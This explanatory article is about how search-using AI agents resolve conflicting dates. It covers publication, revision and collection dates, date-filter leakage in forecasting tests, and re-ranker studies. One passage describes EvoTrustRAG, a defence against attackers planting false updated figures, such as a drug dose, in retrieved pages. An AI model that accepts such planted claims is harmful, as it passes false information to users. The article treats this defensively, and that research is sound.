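# How Web-Browsing AI Agents Resolve Conflicting Dates and Sources by Checking Primary Documents

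## How a browsing agent gets from a question to an answer

A search-augmented agent is a language model that can query a search engine, open web pages and answer from what it finds. ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek all do this in their everyday chat products. Without search, a language model can draw only on its training data, which ends at a date called its knowledge cutoff. If the cutoff falls in January, the model can report the result of an election that March only by looking it up.

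Looking up a date can be difficult because web pages disagree. For the same law, one page may give the day of the vote, another the day the law took effect, and a third a wrong year copied from a fourth. The agent has to choose a single answer, often after seeing only a few lines of each page.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) described an early browsing agent built at OpenAI. GPT-3 was trained to search Bing, follow links, scroll, and quote passages from the page on display, then write its answer from those quotes. WebGPT was trained specifically to use its own browser, whereas general-purpose models now have search as one of several tools and choose when to use it. WebGPT learned mostly by imitating people, while many recent agents learn by reinforcement, from rewards for their own attempts. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave half of the reward for the content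 of a research report, a fifth for its citations, a fifth for its format, and a tenth for using the tools up to six times, where opening a page counts the same as sending another query.

### One question, step by step

Suppose a user asks when the town of Aldermere, an invented place, raised its parking fee to $3 an hour.

The model first determines whether to search. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Web search tool*, Claude searches for information such as recent events, current prices, and facts about people or organizations that might have changed. It answers directly when the request draws on stable knowledge, such as mathematics or established facts. OpenAI tells developers that its models typically search when a prompt asks for something beyond the training cutoff. A parking fee is a current price, so the model searches in this case.

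Next, the agent writes search queries. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how agents do this. It draws on 171,264 conversations donated by 613 recruited users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Nearly 80% of the users' prompts had more than 20 words, while almost all of the agents' queries had fewer than 10 to 15. ChatGPT averaged about three queries per prompt and often sent several at once, while Claude averaged fewer than two and sent them one at a time. When an agent searched in several rounds, its queries grew more specific about dates, places and names, and reused more and more words from earlier results. A wrong year in an early result can therefore end up in the next query and bring back more pages with the same wrong year.

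For Aldermere, the first query might be "Aldermere parking fee increase", and one of the results might look like this:

```
title:     Parking to cost $3 an hour in Aldermere
address:   (a page on the Aldermere Courier's website)
page_age:  March 9, 2026
text:      ...councillors backed the increase by 14 votes to 9.
           Drivers will pay the new fee from the start of...
```

The last field is the snippet, a short extract of the page that a search tool returns with the title and address. Google creates snippets automatically from the page's content and sometimes uses the site's own short description instead, according to its *Control your snippets in search results*. The amount of text that reaches the model differs between tools. OpenAI lets developers choose a low, medium or high setting but doesn't promise an exact length. In newer versions of Anthropic's tool, Claude can write a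 small program to filter the results before reading them, which saves money but could also remove the only line that contains a date.

The result doesn't include the author, the newspaper's sources, or whether the town has published its own record. The extract cuts off just before it gives the day drivers start to pay. The result's only date is in a field that Anthropic defines as "When the site was last updated", which is not the date of anything the council did. Anthropic's own sample result has the same gap. For a query about the mathematician Claude Shannon, who was born on April 30, 1916, it gives his Wikipedia article with a page_age of April 30, 2025.

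Search results also depend on the product, so two agents with the same question may start from quite different evidence. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT's searches returned about 43 web addresses per prompt and DeepSeek's about 14. Amani and colleagues found that Reddit and YouTube dominated the results in ChatGPT and Grok but were absent from Claude's.

### Five kinds of date

Here is the full history of the Aldermere article. All five dates are correct, and they are all different.

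| Kind of date | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Event date | the day on which the thing described happened | March 3: the council votes for the new fee |
| Publication date | the day on which a text first appeared | March 5: the Courier runs its article |
| Revision date | the day on which a text was last changed | March 9: the Courier corrects the vote count |
| Collection date | the day on which a crawler or tool fetched a copy of the text | March 20: a search engine copies the page |
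| Effective date | the day from which a rule, price or decision applies | July 1: drivers begin to pay $3 |

The user asked when the town raised the fee. March 3 is a fair answer if the user meant when the town made the decision, and July 1 is fair if the user meant when the price changed at the machine, so a good answer would give both. March 9, the only date in the result's date field, is wrong however the question is interpreted.

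So two pages can print different dates without contradicting each other. A source conflict exists when two or more retrieved texts give incompatible answers to the same question. If a motoring blog gives June 1 as the start of the new fee and the Courier gives July 1, at least one of them is wrong. Perhaps the blogger worked from an early draft of the proposal. Both are secondary sources, pages that report the contents of a primary document or a witness's account. The primary document is the record issued by the body responsible for the decision, event or measurement, such as a law, a company filing, a court ruling or a scientific paper. In Aldermere it is the council's resolution, which would show the correct date.

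### Opening a page and writing the answer

To read the resolution, the agent has to open it, which means fetching the page's text instead of reading only its snippet. Opening a page is a separate action from searching, and agents skip it for many of the pages they cite. OpenAI lists searching, opening a page, and finding text within a page as the three actions in its tool. It supports the last two only in its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

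Fetching a page adds to the number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and developers pay for. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* gives estimates of about 2,500 tokens for an average web page and 125,000 for a research paper in PDF. The model receives the full text, or as much as fits within any limit the developer has set, along with the time of retrieval, which is a true collection date. The text itself may be older than the live page, because the tool keeps stored copies that Anthropic warns may not match the latest version. If the council amended its resolution yesterday, the agent could open the right page and still read the old version.

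For security reasons, Claude also cannot fetch an address unless it has already appeared in the user's message, in search results or on a page Claude has opened. It therefore cannot guess the address of a primary document, such as Aldermere's council minutes, and try it. A search result or link has to lead there. If the search engine returns only newspapers and blogs, Claude needs a better query or a newspaper article that links to its source.

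Finally, the model writes its answer and cites some of the pages it retrieved. OpenAI offers developers a full list of the addresses consulted and notes that it is often longer than the list of citations. In the donated conversations, the average number of addresses cited per answer ranged from 0.7 for Grok to 4.9 for DeepSeek. Amani and colleagues split answers into single claims and checked each against the retrieved pages. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims were supported by a page that the search returned but the answer did not cite.

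### When the agent does not search

Fewer than 6% of the about 845,000 turns in the donated conversations, each a prompt with its reply, involved a search. Many prompts, such as a request to shorten a cover letter, don't need one. But the model must use what it learned before its cutoff to judge whether that information is still true, and nothing in the information distinguishes facts that have since changed from those that haven't.

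Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, found that GPT-4o made both good and bad decisions about whether to search. When they asked it for the capitals of 249 countries and territories, with search optional, it ran no searches and got every one right. Three other systems searched on 98% to 100% of the same questions but could not improve on a perfect score. The researchers then tried queries trending on Google that day. When asked for the boxer Ricky Hatton's cause of death, GPT-4o reported him as alive. GPT-4o is now an old model, but newer models still have to decide whether to search, and they differ widely in how they do it.

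Amani and colleagues measured how differently. They sent 1,000 identical prompts to four models released between February and May 2026, and let each decide when to search. They then repeated the prompts on which a model had searched, this time with search switched off. Another language model graded all the answers from 1 to 5 for factuality, completeness and relevance. The factuality grades were these:

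| Model | Prompts searched, of 1,000 | With search | Same prompts, search off | Prompts it chose not to search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |

GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825, nearly six times as many. Half of the prompts came from conversations in which ChatGPT had searched, so the sample heavily overrepresents questions that tend to lead to a search, and the counts are a poor guide to everyday use. In the donated conversations, however, Claude had the lowest share of turns with a search, under 3%.

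Part of the difference could come from the standing instructions that each company gives its model. To test this, the researchers swapped the search rules of three OpenAI models, using copies published on the web. Under its own rules, which tell it to err on the side of over-browsing, o4-mini searched on 634 of the prompts. Under GPT-5.3-chat's rules, it searched on 478. GPT-5.3-chat went only from 140 to 169 when given o4-mini's rules. Instructions clearly have an effect, but most of the habit seems to come from the model itself. Developers who want a model to always check the web should probably not rely on an instruction to do so, and would do better to use OpenAI's setting for controlling tool use directly.

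Did searching help? For three of the models it did, by half a point or more on factuality. For Claude, factuality and relevance fell slightly and completeness rose. I would not read much into Claude's small loss of factuality, since the grader received no reference answers, and in a check on 30 samples it came within one point of the human graders' median only 67% of the time. -->

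## Why the dates attached to web pages are often wrong

When an agent searches, it usually has to judge the age of each result from a single date field, if the search tool supplies one. Web pages have no official date like the one a court gives a ruling, so search engines estimate one. They use clues left by the publisher, the publisher's software and their own crawlers, the programs that copy pages for the index, and any of these clues can be wrong.

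### Where a page's date comes from

The date beside a Google search result, which Google calls a byline date, is its estimate of when the page "was updated or published". Readers often can't tell which. Google estimates the date from several clues because, it says, "all factors can be prone to issues".

Google asks publishers to label the date readers see near the headline with words like "Posted" or "Last updated", but many don't. Danny Sullivan, who spoke for Google on search, pointed out in remarks carried by Search Engine Roundtable's *Google before* (2025) that sites have no standard way to show a date, that some show none, and that some give no sign when they update an old page. Other dates on the page can also be mistaken for the page's own. Google (2019) suggested that publishers whose pages showed the wrong date in search results remove the dates next to related stories, and asked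 them not to use the date of an upcoming event as the date of the page. It also told them not to "artificially freshen" a story by giving it a new date without significant new information. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Date Bylines In Search Results Snippets Penalty* (2017), Google can stop showing dates in search results for sites that fake them.

Publishers can also put dates in a page's code, in two standard fields called datePublished and dateModified. Google's sample page has a datePublished of 8 a.m. on July 20, 2021, in a time zone eight hours ahead of universal time. In New York, it was 8 p.m. on July 19. A program that drops the time zone, or a publisher that enters the wrong one, can therefore shift an article's date by a day.

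Web servers send their own date in a header called Last-Modified. According to http.dev, a browser that already has a copy of a page sends this date back, and the server doesn't resend the page if it hasn't changed since. Under an older version of the HTTP standard, reproduced in Connected's *14.29 Last-Modified*, the header's exact meaning depends on the server. For a file, it may be only the time recorded by the file system, which can change when someone copies the file to a new machine.

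Many sites also publish a sitemap, a list of their pages for search engines, which can include a "lastmod" date for each page. Search Engine Land's *Microsoft Bing to rely more on lastmod date in XML sitemap files* reports that Bing found that 79% of sitemaps with the field had correct values and 18% did not. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On lastmod Tag In XML Sitemap*, John Mueller of Google says one cause is that some publishing systems set the field to the current time for every page on the site.

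A page's address can also help date it, since some news sites include the year and month of publication there, and later edits usually don't change it. But a year in the address may refer to the page's subject instead. A page about the 2020 election can keep "2020" in its address through years of edits.

Finally, the crawler records when it fetched the page. The publisher can't alter this record, and it proves the text existed by then, but the text could already have been years old.

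The agent often gets no date at all. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) collected 131,000 results from four commercial search services over two weeks in September 2026, and only 36.8% of the documents had a date, partly because one of the services, Tavily, reports no publication dates. Of the documents with a date, 6.7% had one later than the day of collection, which cannot be a publication date. These were typically sports previews and score pages that carried the date of the upcoming game.

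### The United Airlines story of 2008

On December 10, 2002, the Chicago Tribune published an article about the bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company. Nearly six years later, the same article caused the company's market value to fall briefly by about three quarters.

Late on September 6, 2008, a link to the article appeared in a list of popular business stories on the website of the Sun-Sentinel, a Florida newspaper with the same owner. *Update on United Airlines story* (Cohen, 2008) gives Google's account of what happened next. Google's crawler followed the link. The article had no dateline, but the top of the page showed the date September 7, 2008, because it was already past midnight in Florida. Google News indexed the article as a new story, under the date of the crawl.

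On Monday morning a reporter for an investment newsletter ran a routine search for "bankruptcy 2008" and found the article. The newsletter's publisher told the Los Angeles Times (*Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco*) that the reporter thought it was new because of the date and because the page also had an item on Hurricane Ike, which was then in the news. The reporter sent a summary to Bloomberg, whose terminals traders watch. According to *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009), the summary went out at about 10:53 a.m., when United's shares were at $11.85. By 11:00 they had fallen to $3, erasing roughly $1.2 billion in market value. Nasdaq halted trading at 11:07 and reopened it at 12:30, after United had denied the report. The shares still closed down 11.2%, and investors who had sold at the bottom could not reverse their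 trades.

The text itself contained evidence of its age. It gave United's share price as 97 cents, when the shares had opened that Monday at around $12. Tribune, the newspaper's owner, said in a statement reported by Out-Law News that the reader comments below the text were from 2002, and that apparently no one who passed the story on had "actually bothered to read the story itself". An agent that reads only snippets could easily make the same mistake.

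Google's stored copies also helped show that the link to the old story appeared in the business section before Google News sent readers to it. The copy from 10:17 p.m. Pacific time had no link, the copy from 10:36 did, and the first reader from Google News clicked at 10:39. Tribune had first suggested that Google was to blame for sending readers to the story and so pushing it onto the list of popular stories, but it confirmed that the link came first.

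Even the reports of the incident have problems with dates and times. The Los Angeles Times put the Bloomberg posting at about 11 a.m. Pacific time, which would be 2 p.m. in New York, an hour and a half after trading had resumed. The most likely explanation is a wrong time zone.

### What date filters let through

Search engines let users limit results by date. Google describes its "before:" command as a way to find documents "last updated before a particular date". If it worked exactly as described, a search for pages from before November 2021 would never return a page that mentions an event from 2023.

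Researchers who test AI forecasters have relied on date filters. They ask a model about an event whose outcome is already known and let it search only for pages dated before the event, so that it has to predict the outcome instead of looking it up. Any later fact that gets through spoils the test, so these tests are a good way to find out whether the contents of web pages match their dates.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) collected examples of date filters failing. They searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the search to January through September of that year. One result was dated January 14, 2024 but highlighted the prize.

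El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often date-filtered searches return pages containing information from after the cutoff date. They used 393 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries for each question, and the researchers ran these on Google and DuckDuckGo with the date filter set to the day the question opened. DuckDuckGo returned usable results for 389 of the questions. Information from after the cutoff appeared in 33.2% of the 38,879 pages fetched through Google and 34.5% of the 34,454 fetched through DuckDuckGo.

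Much of that information was harmless, so another model, gpt-oss-120b, scored each page from 0 to 4 according to how much it revealed. A page got a 0 if it had no later information, or only something irrelevant such as a copyright notice with a new year. For each score from 1 to 4, the table gives the share of questions for which at least one page reached that score.

| Score | What the later information does | Google | DuckDuckGo |
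|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | concerns the topic but doesn't help with the answer | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 2 or more | gives a weak hint | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 or more | gives strong evidence, or settles part of the question | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | gives the answer away | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Two people scored 134 of the pages by the same rules. The model matched them exactly on 76.1%, with scores of 0 and 1 counted as the same. Most of its errors were off by one step, and it was fairly reliable at spotting pages that gave the answer away, with an F1 score of 0.82 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect). These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same pages to check their instructions to the model while refining them.

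The late information made the forecasts much more accurate. The researchers tested gpt-oss-120b on 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 and measured its Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability it gave and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The model scored 0.242 with only clean pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with pages rated 3 or 4.

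The figures for whole questions probably overstate the risk for everyday searches, because they count a question if even one of about 100 pages gave the answer away, and most agents read far fewer. The share of pages with information from after the cutoff is more useful here. It was about 46% for Google searches with a 2021 cutoff and 27% for those with a 2025 cutoff, since older pages have had more time to change.

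The study covers two search engines and one forecasting site. The same model served as both judge and forecaster, so it could have made the same mistake about a page in both roles. For long pages, the judge received only the passages most relevant to the question, so it may have missed some leaks.

Date filters in search services built for AI agents also let later information through. Tao and colleagues took 60 questions that had since been settled and repeated the original searches, with each service's filter set to exclude anything published after the original search date. The results nearly revealed the outcome for 43% of the questions with Serper, 60% with Tavily and 92% with Exa. Exa's filter removed every result that Exa had dated after the cutoff, but 61% of the results had no date, and the filter let them all through.

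### How newer facts end up under an old date

El Lahib and colleagues identified four ways this happens.

Some publishers keep adding to a page after they first publish it. One question, with a cutoff of November 11, 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search returned a database of missile launches that its publisher first released in 2017 and updated through 2023. The page's address includes the words "1984-present". The 2017 publication date is correct, but it doesn't apply to most of what an agent would want from the page.

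Other pages are old articles with new material around them. For the same question, the filter let through a 2016 article. Its main text contained nothing recent, but a "related articles" box included a few lines about a December 2023 missile launch that answered the question. When an agent fetches a page as plain text, the box and the article can run together, and the agent may mistake the lines about the launch for part of the 2016 article.

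The third problem is that a page can reveal an answer by omission. One question, opened in October 2021, was whether there would be a war between the US and Iran by 2024. The filter returned a CNN timeline of the conflict between the two countries from 1951 to 2025. It lists no war, so a reader can infer that none took place. Because an omission is weaker evidence than a statement, the researchers never scored one above 3. This page should have been easy to exclude, since its address contains "2025/06".

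The last problem is a false date on the page itself. For a question about new NATO members, with a cutoff in November 2021, the search returned a Council on Foreign Relations page marked as last updated in 2020. Its text mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023, along with facts from 2024. The page's address contains "election2020", which matches the stated date, so an agent that compared the two would still have been misled. Many forecasting systems try to improve on the search engine's filter by also extracting and checking each page's update date, but this page would have passed that check.

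Even when pages are dated correctly, present-day knowledge can affect which ones a search returns. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, a year before the COVID-19 pandemic. The results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only later. The researchers strongly suspect that later knowledge influenced the ranking, but they can't prove it because nobody outside Google can see how the results would have been ranked in 2018. They also describe a similar problem with data. Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer give the original figures. An agent that looks up Enron's 1999 earnings in one of these databases could find the right year but report a number that nobody had seen in 1999.

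### Checking a page's date

The easiest check is to compare the search tool's date field, the date near the headline, and the dates in the page's code and web address. If they agree, that is only weak evidence that the date is right, because the same publishing software may have filled in several of them. A disagreement is more informative and is a good reason to open the page.

Next, the agent can look for the latest event the text describes as having already happened. The publisher must have written or changed that passage no earlier than the day of the event and no later than the day the agent's copy was made. If the Aldermere Courier's article described drivers already paying $3 an hour, that passage would have to date from July 1 or later, even if the search result still showed March 9. The agent should ignore planned events and treat sidebars and reader comments separately from the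 article.

This check is less useful for showing that a text is old, because a new article can be entirely about the past. Figures that the text presents as current are better evidence of its age. Anyone who compared the 97-cent share price in the United article with that morning's price would have known something was wrong.

The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps dated copies of many public pages, which can show when a statement appeared. If the copy from May 3 lacks a sentence and the copy from June 10 has it, the publisher added it between those dates. Google's copies of the Sun-Sentinel page narrowed the window to 19 minutes, but copies in public archives are often months apart, and some pages have no archived copy. El Lahib and colleagues recommend testing forecasters on stored, time-stamped copies of the web, though they did not try this. Tao and colleagues stored their search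 results while the questions were still open. Their AI judge flagged 3% of those stored results as containing later information, compared with 17% to 27% of the results from the filtered searches, and most of the 3% were false alarms or facts already public at the time.

Systems that must keep out later information can combine several filters. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, used four layers:

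1. The search engine, Brave, returns only results dated before the cutoff.
2. A language model reads each result and removes any that contain later information.
3. Data tools, such as one for share prices, return only values up to the cutoff.
4. The system blocks addresses in the question that might show the outcome.

Murphy then had a different model check 2,272 search results that the search engine had already filtered by date. It found later information in 341 of them, or 15%. The language model in the second layer had removed 320 of these, and the remaining 21 made up 1.5% of the results that the forecaster saw. No human verified those judgments. *OracleProto* (2026), a test of AI forecasters with its own filters, found later facts in 137 of 10,000 results that had passed its filter, or 1.37%. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no missed cases in a sample of 1,000 others.

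Murphy's filter also removed 29.9% of the clean results. For example, it removed a page on the usual weather in Dijon because the page mentioned June 2025. Such losses are acceptable in a forecasting test, but an agent answering an ordinary question might lose the one page it needs. The agent would do better to keep a page with a doubtful date, open it, and look for the date of the particular fact it needs to report.

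## How agents handle conflicting and implausible dates

An agent with several dated texts has to work out which dates can be right and which text answers the question. It can rule out some dates from the order of events, since nobody can report the result of a vote before the vote takes place. But models still make two opposite mistakes. They give an old version of a fact when they have a newer one, and they reject a true fact because it is newer than their training data.

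### A procedure for conflicting dates

The agent should first work out which of the five kinds each date is, since dates of different kinds can differ without conflicting. Writing this down before answering helps. Özer and Yıldız (2025), in *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict*, gave models Wikipedia pages about facts that change, such as the team an athlete plays for, and asked about a particular year. They first picked out the questions that Llama 3.1 70B could answer from memory. When they added the latest version of the page, which often mentioned several teams, the model got only 76% of those questions right. When it first turned the page into short entries, each with a subject, a relation, a value and a date, and answered from those, it got 90%. Searching the page for short relevant passages worked equally well. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones probably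 lose less accuracy.

Next, the agent can check the dates against each other. For any passage that reports an event as having happened, this order must hold:

```
event date  ≤  revision date  ≤  collection date  ≤  today
```

If the dates break this order, at least one of them is wrong or belongs to something else on the page. The order excludes the publication date because publishers often add newer facts to old pages. It also excludes the effective date because a rule can apply from long after its announcement, or from before it if the rule is retroactive. A one-day violation may only reflect a time zone difference, so the agent shouldn't reject a page for that alone.

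An agent has to get today's date from the system clock. If it infers the date from its training data, its guess can be a year or more too early, and any date after that guess will look impossible.

Finally, the agent chooses a version. Suppose it has several versions of the same page, where version *i* has the revision date *v*ᵢ, and the question is about day *t*. The rule is:

```
choose the version i with the largest vᵢ such that vᵢ ≤ t
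```

The agent should use the latest version dated on or before the day the user asked about. If Aldermere's parking page listed a fee of $2 in its November 3, 2025 version and $3 in its July 1, 2026 version, the agent should use the November version for a question about May 2026 and the July version for a question about the fee today.

The version this rule selects may describe a change that has not taken effect. If the council had also updated the page on March 4 to announce the coming increase, that version would be the right one for May, but the agent would have to check whether the $3 applied yet. The same problem is common with amended laws. The rule also suits only facts that change, such as a fee or a player's team. For a single past event, the agent should use the latest version, so someone who asks how the council voted should get the count as the Courier corrected it on March 9,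 six days after the vote.

Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, tested the rule by having a program apply it before the models saw the pages. They used an older and a newer version of each of 595 Wikipedia pages and asked five open-weight models about a day before the newer version existed. The models gave the expected answer 15.0 to 30.9 percentage points more often when they saw only the version the rule selected than when they saw both versions with their revision timestamps. The timestamps alone were evidently not enough for the models to apply the rule themselves.

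### An experiment with collection dates

An agent that knows when a publisher revised each version of a page learns nothing more from the date a tool copied it. Search and fetching tools often return this copy date anyway, and the main experiment by Oh and colleagues shows how badly it can mislead a model.

One of their questions was which team the ice-hockey player Jordan Harris played for on July 16, 2025. The model received two versions of his Wikipedia page, with the revision timestamps, and a collection date for each. The researchers then swapped the collection dates and changed nothing else:

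| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Revised | August 30, 2024 | July 8, 2025 |
| Team | Columbus Blue Jackets | Boston Bruins |
| Collected, before the swap | July 17, 2025 | July 16, 2025 |
| Collected, after the swap | July 16, 2025 | July 17, 2025 |

The right answer is Boston in both cases, but after the swap, the older version is the one whose collection date matches the date in the question.

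Across the 595 pages, the swap cut the share of correct answers by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Qwen2.5-72B's share fell from 77.1% to 28.3%, and Phi-4's from 51.0% to 3.7%. The models mostly switched to the older answer, which became 37.6 to 49.8 points more common. The share of correct answers fell by about the same amount on 128 other pages.

The models might have preferred whichever version a tool had collected first, since after the swap that was the older one. To check, the researchers replaced the day after the question date with the day before, so that the older version, when it had the matching date, was collected last. The models still lost 29.0 to 39.6 points on the 497 pages where this change was possible. This arrangement could easily occur in practice, for example when an agent fetches an outdated copy of a page from another site today, while the search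 tool supplies the current page from a copy it made yesterday.

The losses were even larger, at 92.2 to 95.7 points, on 128 invented records, such as a fictional company that moves its headquarters, so the models weren't simply recalling old facts from training. The two dates also didn't have to look identical for losses to occur. When the question's date used the name of the month and the collection dates stayed in figures, the losses were still 31.6 to 53.1 points.

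Swapping the two collection dates had less effect when both fell months after the question date, lowering scores by at most 2.7 points on questions about the later date. This is only partly reassuring, because users often ask about the present, and the agent then fetches its pages on the same day the question is about.

Telling the models not to choose by collection time barely helped. On the 128 pages, the loss was 37.9 to 52.7 points with the original prompt and 37.9 to 50.8 points with that instruction. Explaining that the texts were archived versions of one page didn't help either.

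Step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss more. Qwen3.5-35B lost 11.1 points with its thinking mode on and 30.1 with it off. But results for other reasoning models varied widely. Ministral-3-14B lost 13.1 points and Nemotron-3-Nano lost 51.8.

The strongest models did much better. On the same 128 Wikipedia pages, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost between 0.4 and 2.3 points across high and low reasoning effort, which is too little to distinguish from no effect. On the invented records, both were perfect at high effort. At low effort, GPT-6 Astra lost 0.4 points and Claude lost 14.1, though only one of Claude's 256 answers after the swap gave the older value alone. Most of its other misses contained the right value with extra words or mentioned both values, which the strict scoring counted as wrong. Reasoning can't be switched off completely in either model, so it is unclear how much of the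 improvement comes from reasoning and how much from the models being better in general.

The researchers chose the dates and always supplied two versions, so these losses do not measure how often agents make errors in everyday use. They matter most to developers who use smaller models to read pages cheaply. A sensible precaution is to keep the collection date in the agent's log but leave it out of the prompt whenever a revision date is available. In a separate test, Oh and colleagues showed the five open-weight models the real collection date, which was the same for both versions. Accuracy was 3.5 to 15.2 points lower than without it, although the difference was statistically clear for only three models.

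### Newer labels and older text

Before an agent reads any search results, a model called a re-ranker may have sorted them to put the most useful ones first. If the re-ranker gives dates too much or too little weight, the agent may never see the right version.

In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found evidence that language models gave dates too much weight when ranking passages. They had seven models rank 100 passages for each of 129 search queries, then rank them again with an invented publication date at the start of each passage. The passage in last place got January 1, 2025, and each passage above it got a date one year earlier, so the top one was dated 1926. Some passages moved a long way, in one case 95 places. On average, the top ten passages became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer, depending on the model and the set of queries. This shift was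 modest, since reversing the list would have made them 90 years newer.

The researchers also tested pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. Putting an old date on the passage a model preferred and a recent date on the other reversed up to 25% of the model's choices on average. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are now old, and even among these the larger ones were less affected.

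An, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FRESCO*, found what looks like the opposite problem. They wrote 7,316 questions about facts that change, such as who coaches a football club. For each question, 19 re-rankers had to find the one right passage among 51. The wrong passages came from older texts or from parts of the current page that didn't contain the answer. Every question and passage had a timestamp.

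The scores run from 0 to 100, and a re-ranker that always put the right passage second would get 50. The best re-ranker, Qwen3-Reranker-8B, scored 66.3 when the question explicitly asked for the latest fact, with words like "most recent", and 58.5 when only the present tense implied it. When the re-rankers put wrong passages above the right one, 84% to 98% of those passages were out of date. That range is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 50 wrong passages were outdated to begin with.

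GPT-4o's results are more useful to someone building an agent. Its score was only 49.5, but it put the right passage among the top five for 98.9% of the questions asking for the latest fact. An agent that relied on GPT-4o's first result would often get an old fact, while one that compared the top five would nearly always have the current one available.

The two studies are compatible. The dates in the 2025 experiment were unrelated to which passage was better, but the models still gave them some weight. In *FRESCO* the dates were decisive, but many outdated passages closely matched the question's topic, and the re-rankers gave that match more weight than the dates. An and colleagues think this happens because developers mostly train and test re-rankers on how well a passage fits the topic.

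So a general preference for new pages is a poor solution. The researchers tested TempRALM, an existing method that adds a time score to the relevance score. It scored 77.8 on changing facts, compared with 62.4 for Qwen3-Reranker-8B under its usual instruction. But on ordinary questions with random dates attached, it scored 40.3, compared with 60.9 for Qwen3. A better instruction for the re-ranker avoided most of this drop. The researchers had a language model criticize the re-ranker's mistakes, rewrite its instruction, and combine the versions that worked best. One of the resulting instructions scored 79.2 on changing facts and 59.4 on ordinary questions.

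An agent that correctly picks the newest text can still give a wrong answer if someone has invented the update. *EvoTrustRAG* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore tries to work out why two dated claims disagree. In the paper's example, a 2015 guideline recommends 50 mg of a drug and a 2026 guideline recommends 100 mg. Doctors may have revised the dose, somebody may have planted the new figure, or the pages may not contain enough evidence to tell.

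Their system gives the explanation "this is a real update" a score:

```
S = τ × g
```

Here τ measures, from 0 to 1, how clearly the texts show which claim came first. The other factor, g, measures how well they connect the two claims through a specific event, such as a named revision of the guideline. If the dates are clear (τ = 1) but the newer page mentions only "new evidence" (g = 0.25), the score is 0.25. The system also scores the possibility that either claim was planted. That score rises if the supporting pages look like copies of each other or clash with related facts. The system accepts an explanation only if its score is at least 0.75 and leads the next best by at least 0.25. Otherwise it passes both claims on and marks the conflict as unresolved. When it accepts an update, it keeps the old dose as history, so the agent can still answer a question about 2020.

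On four sets of questions with conflicting texts, the method averaged 81.4% correct, compared with 80.2% for the best competing method and 68.4% for plain retrieval. Its small lead over the best competing method grew on questions about how things used to be, where the method got 79.1%, the best competitor 74.0%, and plain retrieval 48.2%. The main tests used Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model.

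The system has only the pages already retrieved, so it can't recover the truth if they all repeat the same false story. An attacker can invent a detailed event as well as a date. An agent with web access has the better option of looking for the 2026 guideline itself.

### Rejecting true dates after the cutoff

On the morning of January 3, 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. A few hours later, Wired asked four AI services why the US had done it. According to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, which quotes Wired's article, the services were the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, along with the AI search service Perplexity.

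When asked about the US capture of Nicolás Maduro, ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and blamed the user's confusion on things like sensational headlines and misinformation on social media, as Marcus recounts in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*. Perplexity also denied the capture and said that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025". Gemini got the story right. Claude first replied that the event had not happened as of its knowledge cutoff in January 2025, but then searched, listed ten news sources and summarized the morning's events, according to Wired's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*.

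Wired attributed the failures to old training data. The version of ChatGPT it used had a cutoff in September 2024, and the magazine called the denials "expected behavior". The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When it asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the problem was inconsistency in when ChatGPT searches.

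The Tow Center's explanation of ChatGPT's mistake is the stronger one. Old training data explains where the wrong answer came from, but Claude's data was old too, and one search corrected its answer. Still, the evidence is a single retest two days later, and AI companies don't disclose how their products decide when to search. A Perplexity spokesperson gave Wired a different reason for that company's mistake, saying its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", and such questions get less computing power.

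Neither explanation accounts for how certain the denials were. A model with a cutoff in September 2024 has no evidence either way about January 2026. Without searching, it can properly say only that it has no record of the event.

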